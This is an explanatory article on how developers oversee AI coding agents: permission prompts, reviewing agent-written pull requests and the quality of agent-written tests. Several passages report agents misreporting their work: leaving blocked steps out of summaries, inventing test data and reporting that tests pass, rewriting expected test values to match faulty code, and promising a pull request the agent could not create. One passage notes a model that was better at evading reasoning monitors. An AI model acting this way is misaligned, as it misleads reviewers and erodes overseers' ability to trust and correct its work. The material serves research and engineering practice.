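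Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Many of the rules covered an entire interpreter such as Python, which lets the agent run almost anything without a prompt.

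### Neglect or a shift to monitoring

Experienced users are more likely to let an agent work without manual approval, but they also interrupt it more often. In the Claude Code data that Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns. A turn is the agent's work between a user's request and the agent's next stop.

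Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which newcomers approve every step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. The company also says that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that part of the rise in automatic approval may just be people finding the setting, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day or more, and may have been keener on automation from the start.

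The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. This figure doesn't show whether they were watching. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and many turns presumably need no correction, so a developer who watches closely can leave the same record as one who isn't watching at all.

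In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, but 40.2% let an agent run with little active monitoring. Wu and colleagues found that giving agents more freedom went with looser approval in 48 of 77 comparisons. It did not go with more safeguards in any of 110 comparisons, which suggests that developers were not replacing approval with other protection. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents logged or audited agent actions, so most had no systematic record to check afterwards.

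Timing is the bigger problem for monitoring, because a deletion or an upload can finish before anyone has read the command. A wrong approach takes minutes to unfold, and the developer can discard the result. In the same survey, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

The shift from approval to monitoring is therefore reasonable for edits inside a project under version control, provided that someone is watching or will review the diff. Monitoring comes too late for commands that delete data outside the project, read secrets or touch live systems, and it is negligent to stop requiring approval for these without another barrier. Many developers seem to make this distinction in principle. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant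 permission in a controlled or isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage.

Wu and colleagues also asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. Developers asked for more reliable work in 66% of the 175 usable answers, for a way to see what the agent does and why in 35%, and for firm limits on what it can access in 34%. They mentioned being able to undo the agent's mistakes in only 19%, although whether watching an agent is enough depends largely on whether its mistakes can be undone.

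## Reviewing code that an agent wrote

Permission prompts cover what an agent does while it works. Once it has finished, someone has to decide whether to merge the diff into the shared code. In code review, a developer works out what a change is for, checks that it does only that, looks for faults, runs it and judges whether the team could maintain it. These steps are the same whoever wrote the code, but a reviewer can take much of a colleague's change on trust, because the colleague had to understand the problem to write the code and can usually remember why they wrote it that way.

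For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests that AI had largely written. Most respondents (78.2%) had reviewed at least ten. The researchers distinguish "reviewability" from correctness. A correct change can still be hard to review if nobody explains it, tests it or answers for it, and the reviewer then has to do that work.

### Recovering the intent

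Suppose a colleague is reviewing the shop's voucher change. The diff subtracts vouchers before it calculates tax, and the reviewer wants to know whether someone decided on that order. A human author could explain. The agent will also give an answer, but in a new session it has only the code and any stored notes to work from, so it infers a likely reason much as the reviewer would. The developer who delegated the task is the closest thing to an author, but may never have thought about tax.

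When Rahman and colleagues asked how communication changes with AI-written pull requests, 37.9% of the 195 substantive answers mentioned missing intent or project context. One respondent complained of having to supply the same unwritten background knowledge "over and over again."

Records of real reviews show a shift in what people ask. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each conversation is a thread of comments attached to one block of changed lines. People reviewed other people's code in 116,874 of the conversations and agents' code in 6,519. AI reviewers started the rest.

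Questions about the reasons for a change or how it was meant to work made up 31% of people's opening comments on human code but only 17% on agents' code. Reviewers were also more likely to give an agent a bare instruction, without a question or a criticism (32.6% of comments, against 11.7% for human code). This suggests that many reviewers see little point in asking an agent to explain a change, though they might also ask fewer questions because agents' code is easier to understand or because agents get simpler tasks.

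### Checking the scope

Next, the reviewer compares the diff with the request. If the voucher change also upgrades the payment package and reformats the checkout page, those parts need a reason or a separate pull request. Developers often find additions like these when they watch their agents work, but a reviewer who wasn't watching has to find them in the finished diff.

In one 16-turn conversation that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent said it would revert them and create one. When the reviewer asked where the new pull request was, the agent replied that it couldn't create pull requests.

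On average, conversations about agents' code had 11.8% more comments than conversations about human code. The average for human code was only 1.76 comments, so the difference is about one extra comment in every five conversations. The count also includes the agent's replies, so an agent that answers every remark raises it even if the reviewer does nothing more. In two thirds of the conversations about agents' code, an agent replied to the reviewer's first comments.

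Another weakness of the comparison is that Zhong and colleagues identified agents' code by the account that opened the pull request. A change written by Claude Code counted as human if a developer submitted it under their own name. The figure therefore mostly describes agents that open their own pull requests, and it predates the newest models by a year.

The size of pull requests probably matters more than the length of any one thread. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders…* that 67% said pull requests had grown, and half said each developer now opened at least 25% more of them than before AI tools. Code review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery for 45%. CodeRabbit, which sells AI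 code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies see review as a bottleneck. But in a survey by Rahman and colleagues, which had no such sponsor, 77.8% of practitioners also said they had more pull requests to review on their own projects.

Some reviewers refuse to read large changes whole. Among Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 51.0% postpone or skip very large AI-written pull requests that have not been split up. One respondent now asks for a series of small refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, instead of reviewing a broad generated one in a single pass.

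### Reading for faults and running the code

Faults in generated code can be hard to see because the code around them looks competent. The agent might write this function for the shop:

```python
def price_after_vouchers(order):
    try:
        return order.total - sum(v.amount for v in order.vouchers)
    except AttributeError:
        return order.total
```

The function subtracts the vouchers from the order total. If any voucher has no amount, it ignores them all and returns the full total instead of crashing. If the shop also issues percentage vouchers, which store a rate and no amount, a single one makes the total wrong, even though the code looks like careful error handling. For example, a 55-euro order with 20% off costs 44 euros and should carry a delivery charge, but the function returns 55 euros and the order ships free. The agent's test passes because it uses a 10-euro voucher,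 which doesn't expose the bug.

Those five lines look correct. To find the fault, a reviewer has to know about percentage vouchers or ask what could cause the error. If a colleague who works on the shop had written the code, they might have known about the vouchers, and clumsy code would have hinted that they were unsure. An agent can write tidy code even without that information.

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 62.5% of the 200 substantive answers about changed reviewing habits described more active checking, such as running the code locally, trying unusual inputs or testing for security problems. One respondent used to skim boilerplate and new tests but now examines them most closely.

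The same survey asked how likely people were to accept a change that had passed CI without asking for more explanation. These are the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely":

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactor with no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
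| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest drop is for refactors. A refactor is supposed to leave everything else working, but passing tests are evidence of this only for the behaviour they check. For the rest, reviewers seem to rely on the author having thought about it. The small gaps near the bottom of the table are less reassuring than they look, because hardly anyone would accept those changes unexplained from a person either.

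The table probably overstates the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned extra explanation from a human. The researchers therefore treat the gaps as upper limits.

Running the program can resolve doubts that remain after reading the code. In the shop, the reviewer could place an order with a percentage voucher and check the delivery charge. Respondents also wanted contributors to supply evidence suited to the risk, such as a plan for undoing a database change, measurements for a claimed speed-up, or a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. That difference in results at least shows that the test responds to the change.

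### Judging whether the team can maintain it

A change that works today may still be hard to maintain. The next person who edits the shop's vouchers has to find the function, understand it and change it without breaking the checkout. When a human wrote the code, that person is often the author or someone who sits near the author. Many reviewers therefore want someone to fill that role for AI-written code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 41.8% wanted evidence, before reviewing an AI-written change, that a known human would maintain it.

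Companies don't agree on who should be accountable for code that an agent wrote. LeadDev asked who is accountable for a change in production when one agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. According to Kerner, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it.

Most coding benchmarks check only whether the code passes hidden tests. FrontierCode 2.0, which Devin's maker Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published with the model in November 2026. If the grading is sound, reviewers still need to send back many of the changes written by even the strongest public model.

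### Checking the agent's own account

Agents usually finish with a summary of what they did. This often becomes the pull request description, which is the first thing a reviewer reads. The summary can be wrong, and it is most misleading when it leaves something out.

Suppose the shop's developer asked the agent to test the voucher change against a file of last month's orders. The file was missing, so the agent made up ten orders and tested the change on those. It correctly reports in its summary that the tests pass. The reviewer assumes the change works on real orders, and may not notice anything in the diff to suggest otherwise.

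OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026) notes in his review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests. In some tests, however, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

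OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced the omissions. This is encouraging because developers can put similar instructions in a guidance file. But such instructions may not prevent every omission, and two tests can't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary work. A newer, more capable model also did worse on this problem than its predecessor, so teams can't assume that an upgrade will make summaries more honest.

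Some claims in an agent's summary are easy to check. CI will show whether the tests pass, and if the agent says it opened the checkout page, the session log will show whether it did. Omissions are harder to catch because the summary contains no claim to look up. The reviewer has to search the log for failed commands and missing files, or ask the agent what it couldn't do and then check the answer. A second agent that sees only the diff can't do this.

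### How well reviewers understand what they approve

In LeadDev's survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before it was merged. However, Kerner reports that when reviewing, 58% of the same respondents understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

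Some of the other 74% may still be fairly confident, and people may overestimate how well they understand their colleagues' code. Still, the answers fit the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which the demand developers most often rated as heavy was understanding code they hadn't written. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a similar "comprehension gap", although the survey behind it was done for Undo, which sells debugging tools.

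All of these surveys measure confidence, which can differ a lot from understanding. Researchers could measure understanding more directly by showing reviewers a change they had approved and asking what it does with an input they hadn't seen. In the shop, a reviewer who understands the voucher function can predict that the 55-euro order will ship free with a percentage voucher. Another reviewer might wrongly predict a delivery charge but feel just as sure of the code, and a questionnaire would give both the same result.

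Reviewers also need to understand more than a single function to judge its effect on the rest of the system. Only 18% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the architecture and how far the damage could spread if it failed.

### Does someone have to read every line?

An earlier report by LeadDev found that 57% of organisations required full manual review of all AI-generated code, though some may not enforce it. The best argument for full review is that reading can reveal problems nobody thought to look for. For example, no one had told the agent about the shop's percentage vouchers, so neither the plan nor the tests mentioned them. A reviewer who knows the shop might see the word `amount` in the code and remember that these vouchers exist.

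Reading the code also keeps knowledge of the software in the team. If nobody reads the voucher code, the team won't know how it works when it breaks. *Code Review is a Conversation* (2026), a research agenda for AI review assistants, counts the knowledge produced during review as part of the long-term value of review, alongside the accepted code.

But a rule that requires people to read code may not give them time to do it. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that people can't read so much code line by line and still do the rest of their jobs, "so people skim." He has a product to sell, but the growing pull requests and the 58% who don't follow every detail support his claim. An approval doesn't show whether the reviewer studied the change or skimmed it, so the record of review is less useful than it looks.

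A more radical answer is to stop reading most of the code and check its behaviour against a specification and tests. Programmers began doing something like this long ago with compilers, and hardly anyone now reads the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. A specification is also shorter than the code and changes less often, so reviewers gain more from reading it carefully. The SkyWalking maintainer relied heavily on checking behaviour when he compared the new engine's results with the old one's.

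The comparison with compilers fails because a request in English is less exact than a program. A compiler applies the exact rules of a programming language the same way every time, while an agent has to fill the gaps in the request. In *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, Eisele (2026) recalls his earlier argument that agentic development needs enough specification to make correctness checkable. For the SkyWalking rewrite, the old engine supplied most of that specification. For the shop, someone would have to think of percentage vouchers, gift cards and every other case in advance, and the agent's tests may miss the same cases as its code. Even a complete specification of behaviour wouldn't show whether the code was repetitive or hard to change, and the SkyWalking maintainer still had to review the code.

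Gill prefers to base review on risk, with an engineer who owns the area checking any change to payments, access rights, database structure or interfaces that other programs depend on, regardless of who wrote the code. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes ship without human review. The company keeps a record of the faults in each engineer's work. Engineers who skip review on a risky change must have a colleague check what they submit until their record improves.

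Reviewing risky changes closely and skimming the rest puts reviewers' limited attention where a mistake would do the most harm, and it makes skimming an open policy. But it is hard to know which changes are risky. In LeadDev's survey, 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. Size is a poor guide, since the shop's first delivery bug was a single missing character. A list of sensitive files works better because a team can write it before a change arrives, but it misses a harmless-looking file that the payment code uses.

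Low-risk code also needs some independent check if no person reads it. In LeadDev's survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code the same agents had written. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst, told Kerner he wouldn't use the agent that generated the code as the final validator. If an agent had no information about percentage vouchers when it wrote a function, its review of that function will probably miss them too.

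Of the three approaches, reading by risk makes the most sense for a team that already has more code than it can read properly. A small team with a manageable flow of changes loses more than it gains, because it misses the faults that reviewers find by chance and the shared knowledge that comes from reading. Either team can tell whether it has chosen the right changes to read only by counting the faults that get past review. Just 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations counted them.

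## The tests that agents write

A team that reads only its riskiest changes relies on tests to catch faults in the rest. Often the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests, and reviewers are fairly lenient with them. Most respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues would probably accept agent-written tests without further explanation once CI had passed.

### How an agent comes to write a test

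An agent may write a test because the developer asked for one, because a guidance file requires it, or because the harness suggests it. For example, the default prompt of mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness used in research, includes the line "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust." Models respond to this very differently. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed runs in which six models from late 2025 worked on the same 500 bug reports with this harness. Claude Opus 4.5 created new test files for 83.6% of the reports, and GPT-5.2 did so for 2.4%.

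An agent usually writes a test by reading the function it has just changed, picking some inputs and working out what the function should return. If the test fails, either the code or the test is wrong, and a careful developer would find out which. An agent can do the same, or it can change the expected value to whatever the code returned, as Claude Code sometimes did during the SkyWalking rewrite.

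Many automatic test generators are designed to assume that the code is correct, so they repair or discard any test that fails (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026, *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*). They do this even when a test fails because it has found a real bug, which removes the evidence of that bug.

### When code and test share a mistake

Suppose the online shop lets customers return an order within 30 days of receiving it. The agent writes a function that counts from the wrong date:

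```python
def can_return(order, today):
    return (today - order.ordered_on).days <= 30
```

The agent then reads this function and writes a test for it:

```python
def test_return_refused_after_30_days():
    order = Order(ordered_on=date(2026, 3, 1),
                  delivered_on=date(2026, 3, 8))
    assert can_return(order, date(2026, 4, 2)) is False
```

On 2 April, 32 days have passed since the customer placed the order, but only 25 since it arrived, so the shop should accept the return. Coverage of the function is 100%, but the function refuses the return, and the test passes because it checks for a refusal.

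If the agent had written the test from the shop's rule without looking at the function, it could have used the same dates and expected the shop to accept the return. That test would have failed and exposed the bug.

The dates in the faulty test are fine, and only the expected value is wrong. This is the usual pattern, at least for a small model. *Nexus* (2025) examined incorrect tests written by GPT-4.1-nano for six benchmarks and found that the expected output was wrong in about 80% to 91% of them.

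A language model bases its output on everything in its context, so a faulty function can influence the test that follows it. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models write short Python programs, kept only the faulty ones, and asked the same models for tests. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests that it wrote in a fresh session from the task description alone.

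Giving the models both the code and the description was only 1.9 percentage points better than giving them the code alone, which suggests that they relied mainly on the code once they could see it. Asking them to reason step by step or check their own tests didn't close the gap. When the models had the description, average line coverage was between 95% and 99% with or without the code, so a coverage report wouldn't have revealed the problem.

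Both detection rates are low partly because the researchers chose the faulty program that was hardest to catch for each task. Most of the models were also small and cheap, and stronger models may notice more contradictions between code and description. It is still worth asking for the tests in a new session that contains the request but not the code, because this takes little effort. It won't help if the request itself is ambiguous.

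Charoosaei and colleagues tested a harder case, where the model is given the code but no description of what it should do. They planted small faults in 145 past pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects, and kept those that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty versions. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of these tests were "fault-enforcing", meaning that, like the return test, they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. The rest gave the same result on both versions.

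In one SciPy case, the planted fault made an ordinary call raise an error, and the generated test required that error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the tests that revealed a fault. The faults were artificial, so the rates may differ for real mistakes. Still, a reviewer with little time could start with the new tests that expect an error and check whether the program should fail there.

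### What agents add to a test suite

These experiments show how generated tests can go wrong, but not which tests end up in real projects. Milanese and colleagues studied 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Coding agents had left traces in 18,375 of them. The researchers call these pull requests "agent-supported" because a developer may have written part of the change.

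The main results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For pull requests of 50 lines, the researchers' statistical model predicts that 56.4% of the agent-supported ones change test code, which gives odds of 56.4 to 43.6, or 1.29. For the other pull requests the prediction is 43.8%, which gives odds of 0.78. Dividing 1.29 by 0.78 gives an odds ratio of about 1.65, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Although the odds are about 65% higher for agent-supported pull requests, the predicted percentage that change test code is only 29% higher.

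Within the same project and for changes of the same size, agent-supported pull requests added tests more often than other pull requests, with odds ratios of 1.50 to 1.58 depending on how the tests related to the rest of the change. They modified existing tests less often (0.70 to 0.76) and deleted them less often (0.51 to 0.77). Out of every 100 pull requests, about 7 to 10 more added a test, 5 to 8 fewer modified one and 1 to 4 fewer deleted one. This matters because someone has to update the tests that no longer fit when the code changes later.

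A comparison that ignores projects would miss much of this. When Milanese and colleagues pooled all the pull requests, 60.1% of the agent-supported ones changed test code, compared with 59.4% of the others. An invented example with two projects shows how a real difference can disappear:

| | People's changes with tests | Agents' changes with tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Project A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
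| Project B | 25 of 50 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Both together | 105 of 150 (70%) | 105 of 150 (70%) |

Agents include tests more often in both projects. But they do most of their work in project B, where everyone tests less, which lowers their overall rate. The real data had the same problem, because agent-supported pull requests were concentrated in projects that tested less.

The difference also varies a lot between projects. The researchers estimate that agent-supported changes include tests more often in about 70% of projects and less often in the rest. Most of the projects were small and young, with a median of three contributors. Developers may also give agents tasks that call for new tests, so the difference may come from the task as much as from the agent.

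The tests that agents added looked much like those that developers wrote in the same project. Among tests of equal length with at least one assertion (an explicit check), agents' tests averaged 2.39 assertions and developers' tests 2.36. Fewer of the agents' tests had no assertions (6.4%, compared with 10.6% of developers' tests). A test without assertions fails only if the program crashes. However, the researchers did not count checks in separate helper functions, which developers used more than agents did, so the agents' advantage may be smaller than it looks.

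Of the existing tests modified in agent-supported pull requests, 0.79% lost all their checks, compared with 0.49% in other pull requests. Most of these cases were in a few projects. A reviewer can spot the problem in seconds by looking for deleted assertions in the diff.

### Tests that check only a stand-in

Some parts of a program are awkward to run in a test. A test of the shop's checkout shouldn't charge a real credit card, for example. Developers therefore replace the payment service with a mock, a stand-in that gives a prepared answer. This makes the test fast and repeatable, but a mock in the wrong place can make it worthless:

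```python
def test_delivery_charge_after_voucher():
    shop = Mock()
    shop.delivery_charge.return_value = 5
    assert shop.delivery_charge(total=55, voucher=10) == 5
```

The second line creates the stand-in, the third sets its answer to 5, and the fourth checks that the answer is 5. The shop's real function never runs, so the test would still pass if someone deleted that function.

Misleading mocks are usually harder to spot. A test might run the real checkout and replace only the payment service, which is reasonable. But if the payment company later expects amounts in cents instead of euros, the mock will still accept euros, so the test will pass while customers pay the wrong amount.

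In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) looked for mocks in more than 1.2 million commits made in 2025 to 2,168 Python, JavaScript or TypeScript projects. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. They identified mocks by searching for names containing words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake", and this method was right in 94 of the 100 commits they checked by hand.

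Hora and Robbes suspect that agents overuse mocks because tests with mocks are easier to generate. They quote the programmer Kent Beck, who complained that an AI tool would choose a mock "even though the actual object is fine." But a count of mocks can't show how many were unnecessary. Hora and Robbes also pooled their projects, so part of the gap may come from which projects use agents. In projects with more agent activity, the gap was a little smaller, at 36% to 28%.

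Milanese and colleagues found no such difference within Java projects. Their odds ratio for creating a mock was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.19, whereas the figures of 36% and 26% correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.6. The two studies covered different languages and counted mocks differently. Hora and Robbes counted a commit if it added any mock anywhere in its test files, so larger commits had more chances to be counted. Milanese and colleagues counted only mocks that a single test created for itself, not those shared by several tests. Agents may therefore use more mocks in some languages, but it isn't clear that they use more than their human colleagues on the same project. A team that sees too many mocks can add a rule to the guidance file, such as using them only for outside services.

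### Why studies disagree on smells and coverage

A test smell is a pattern in a test's design that makes the test harder to understand or change, even if it finds faults reliably. Suppose one test of the checkout covers the price, the delivery charge, the tax and the confirmation email. When it fails, a developer may have to work out which of the four checks failed. This smell is called Assertion Roulette.

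Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Testing with AI Agents* that agents may be prone to it. In TypeScript projects with a lot of AI-written tests, those tests had a median of two assertions, compared with one in human-written tests. But a test with two assertions isn't necessarily confusing. Milanese and colleagues ran a smell detector and found that agent-supported pull requests introduced fewer smells than others when they added tests, but more when they modified them. Both differences were barely significant, and neither appeared when the researchers compared individual tests.

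Some of this disagreement comes from what the studies compared. Yoshimoto and colleagues pooled tests from nine projects and counted a test as human-written if a person had written any line of it. Milanese and colleagues compared tests of the same length within each project, and the difference in assertions almost disappeared. Milanese and colleagues' two results on smells may conflict because some smells are in setup code that many tests share. Such smells count fully towards a pull request but only partly towards any single test. A few very large pull requests may also have dominated the totals. So far, there is no good evidence that agents' tests have more smells than people's tests.

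The coverage results depend even more on the measure. Yoshimoto and colleagues could measure coverage in only three projects, with 59 AI-written commits between them. In two of the projects, these commits raised the share of statements that the tests execute by an average of 0.07 and 0.03 percentage points, while human commits slightly lowered it. In the third, neither group changed it. A single commit barely affects the coverage of a whole project, and a commit that adds a large feature with a few tests can lower it. The comparison may therefore reflect the size of people's features more than the quality of their tests.

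Milanese and colleagues looked at the new lines in each pull request instead. The projects' tests executed 51.3% of the new lines in agent-supported pull requests and 48.1% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In pull requests that changed only tests, agents' tests covered 44.5% of the classes they ran, compared with 55.6% for developers' tests, but only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups.

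A stricter measure is how much the new tests add to the existing ones. Milanese and colleagues cite work by Dipongkor and colleagues, who ran the same code with and without the tests that agents had changed. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, those tests raised the coverage of new lines in only 35.9% of the Java ones and 22.5% of the Python ones. Existing tests already covered 61.5% of the new lines in Java, which may partly explain why so few Java pull requests gained coverage. They covered only 27.0% in Python, so most of the new code there still needed tests.

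### Edge cases and flaky tests

Tests are most useful when they check edge cases, where programs tend to break. Flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the code, are the least useful. For example, a test might create an order that arrived exactly 30 days ago and then check that the customer can return it today. If the clock passes midnight between those two steps, the order is 31 days old and the test fails. Random numbers, network connections and leftover files can also make a test flaky. Developers who often see these false failures may start to ignore real ones.

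Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, compared edge cases and possible causes of flakiness in 204,673 test files, 179,732 of them written by agents. A program scanned the Python code for typical edge cases, such as zero, an empty list or a missing value. It found an average of 0.62 kinds of edge case per file in a random sample of the agents' files and 0.32 in the human files. The agents' files also had more patterns that can cause flakiness, such as random numbers and file access (0.41 per file, compared with 0.30).

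These figures describe what the code looks like, and a test with a risky pattern, such as opening a file, can still be stable. The researchers planned to run each suspicious test 100 times but report no results from this. The averages also don't adjust for file length, and a longer file has more room for both edge cases and risky patterns.

The scan found no test by an agent or a person that used −1, which is hard to believe in so many files and suggests a fault in the scan. Python's parser represents −1 as a minus sign applied to the number 1, so a search for −1 as a single constant can't find it.

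Agents may still test more of the standard edge cases, because a model can list zero, an empty list and a missing value for almost any function. The shop's percentage vouchers are an edge case too, but an agent can test them only if it knows they exist.

### Tests for the task and tests to keep

Some tests are only meant to help the agent finish its task. To investigate the return bug, an agent could write a temporary file that calls the function with several dates and prints the results, perhaps without any assertions. It would then read the output, correct the function and delete the file.

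Chen and colleagues found that the test files in their runs were mostly of this kind. All five models that wrote enough tests to compare used more statements that print values than assertions. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 such statements and 5 assertions per task.

Models that wrote more of these files didn't tend to solve more tasks. GPT-5.2 almost never wrote one and solved 71.8% of the 500 tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% of the tasks and solved 63.4%. These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions. They asked two models to write new test files and told two others not to, then compared each model with its earlier runs. The last column shows the change in input tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and customers usually pay for.

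| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved, before and after | Input tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No new test files | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | No new test files | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of tasks solved was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 new tasks but failed 27 that it had solved before. Gemini's token use fell slightly, but that drop was not significant either. The other three models used clearly more tokens when they wrote test files.

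Testing may still be useful to an agent. Models that couldn't write new test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code directly. The results also don't rule out a real loss, of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi. *REAgent* (2026), which describes an agent that works from detailed requirements, reports that even imperfect tests can improve results substantially. In its experiments, plain prompting produced correct tests only 13% of the time, while its own method did so 23% to 46% of the time. If most of an agent's tests are wrong, asking for more of them won't help much, but improving them might.

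The experiment by Chen and colleagues also can't measure the value of a test that the team keeps. Each run ended when the agent submitted its fix, but a kept test may be useful months later, when someone else breaks the function. Until then it takes up time in every CI run, and developers will treat its expected value as the correct behaviour. So it makes sense to delete the temporary files and check the expected values in the remaining tests against the original request. In the return test, this check would show that 2 April is only 25 days after delivery.

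## Keeping tests correct as the code changes

*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of tests that may need work when code changes: breaking tests, which fail and need an update; stale tests, which need an update even though they still pass; and missing tests, which the new behaviour needs but nobody has written yet.

### One small change to jsoup

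jsoup is a popular Java library for reading and writing HTML, the language of web pages. It can add line breaks and indentation to make a page's code easier to read. In one commit, a developer changed 12 lines that decide whether an element such as a link gets its own line. Before the change, a link at the start of a block stayed on the same line if a blank space came before it. Now jsoup ignores the space and puts the link on a new, indented line. In simplified form, the old output looked like this:

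```html
<div><a>Home</a></div>
```

The new output looks like this:

```html
<div>
 <a>Home</a>
</div>
```

Three existing tests compared jsoup's output with the old layout, so they failed. Two of them were in a different part of the project from the changed code. The developer wanted the new layout, so the fix was to replace the expected text in all three.

A fourth test, `unwrap`, removed the line breaks from the output before comparing it, so the old and new layouts gave the same result. It kept passing, but it would also have passed if someone later broke the new layout. The developer rewrote it to compare the formatted output directly.

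No test covered the new rule, so the developer added one that puts a link after ordinary text, after a line break and after a blank space, and checks the indentation each time. In total, 12 changed lines led to work on five tests in three files.

### Finding the tests that need work

Shang and colleagues turned this commit and 313 others, from 10 Java projects, into a benchmark called TEBench. For each task, they kept the developers' new code but put the old tests back. They told the agent that the code had changed and the tests might be outdated. Then they compared the agent's test edits and additions with the developers' own. Of the 314 commits, 219 needed more than one kind of upkeep.

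The main score, F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's test changes that match the developers' changes. Recall is the share of the developers' changes that the agent also made. Suppose an agent fixes the three failing jsoup tests and stops. Its precision is 100%, because the developer changed all three as well. Its recall is 60%, because it found three of the five. F1 is then 75%:

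```text
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
   = 2 × 1.0 × 0.6 / 1.6
   = 0.75
```

The formula pulls the score towards the lower of the two measures, so an agent can't do well by editing everything. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple program that lists every test that directly calls the changed code. Its recall was 66.1%, higher than any agent's, but it listed more than 39,000 tests that the developers hadn't changed, so its precision was 2.0% and its F1 was 4.0%.

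The agents' F1 scores ranged from 45.7% to 49.4%. Codex scored highest, with a precision of 43.4% and a recall of 57.4%. That means the developers hadn't made more than half of the test changes Codex made, and Codex missed about two in five of the changes they did make.

Shang and colleagues tested seven configurations: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.3 Codex, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. These models came out between December 2025 and February 2026, so current ones may score higher. But the choice of model and harness made little difference, which suggests that all seven struggled for similar reasons.

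The agents were best at finding breaking tests, with an average F1 of 59.9%, followed by missing tests at 52.9%. They were much worse at finding stale tests, at 35.8%. When the developers had changed a single test, the agents changed about 3.6 on average, which leaves the reviewer with extra edits to check.

### Why running the tests doesn't reveal a stale one

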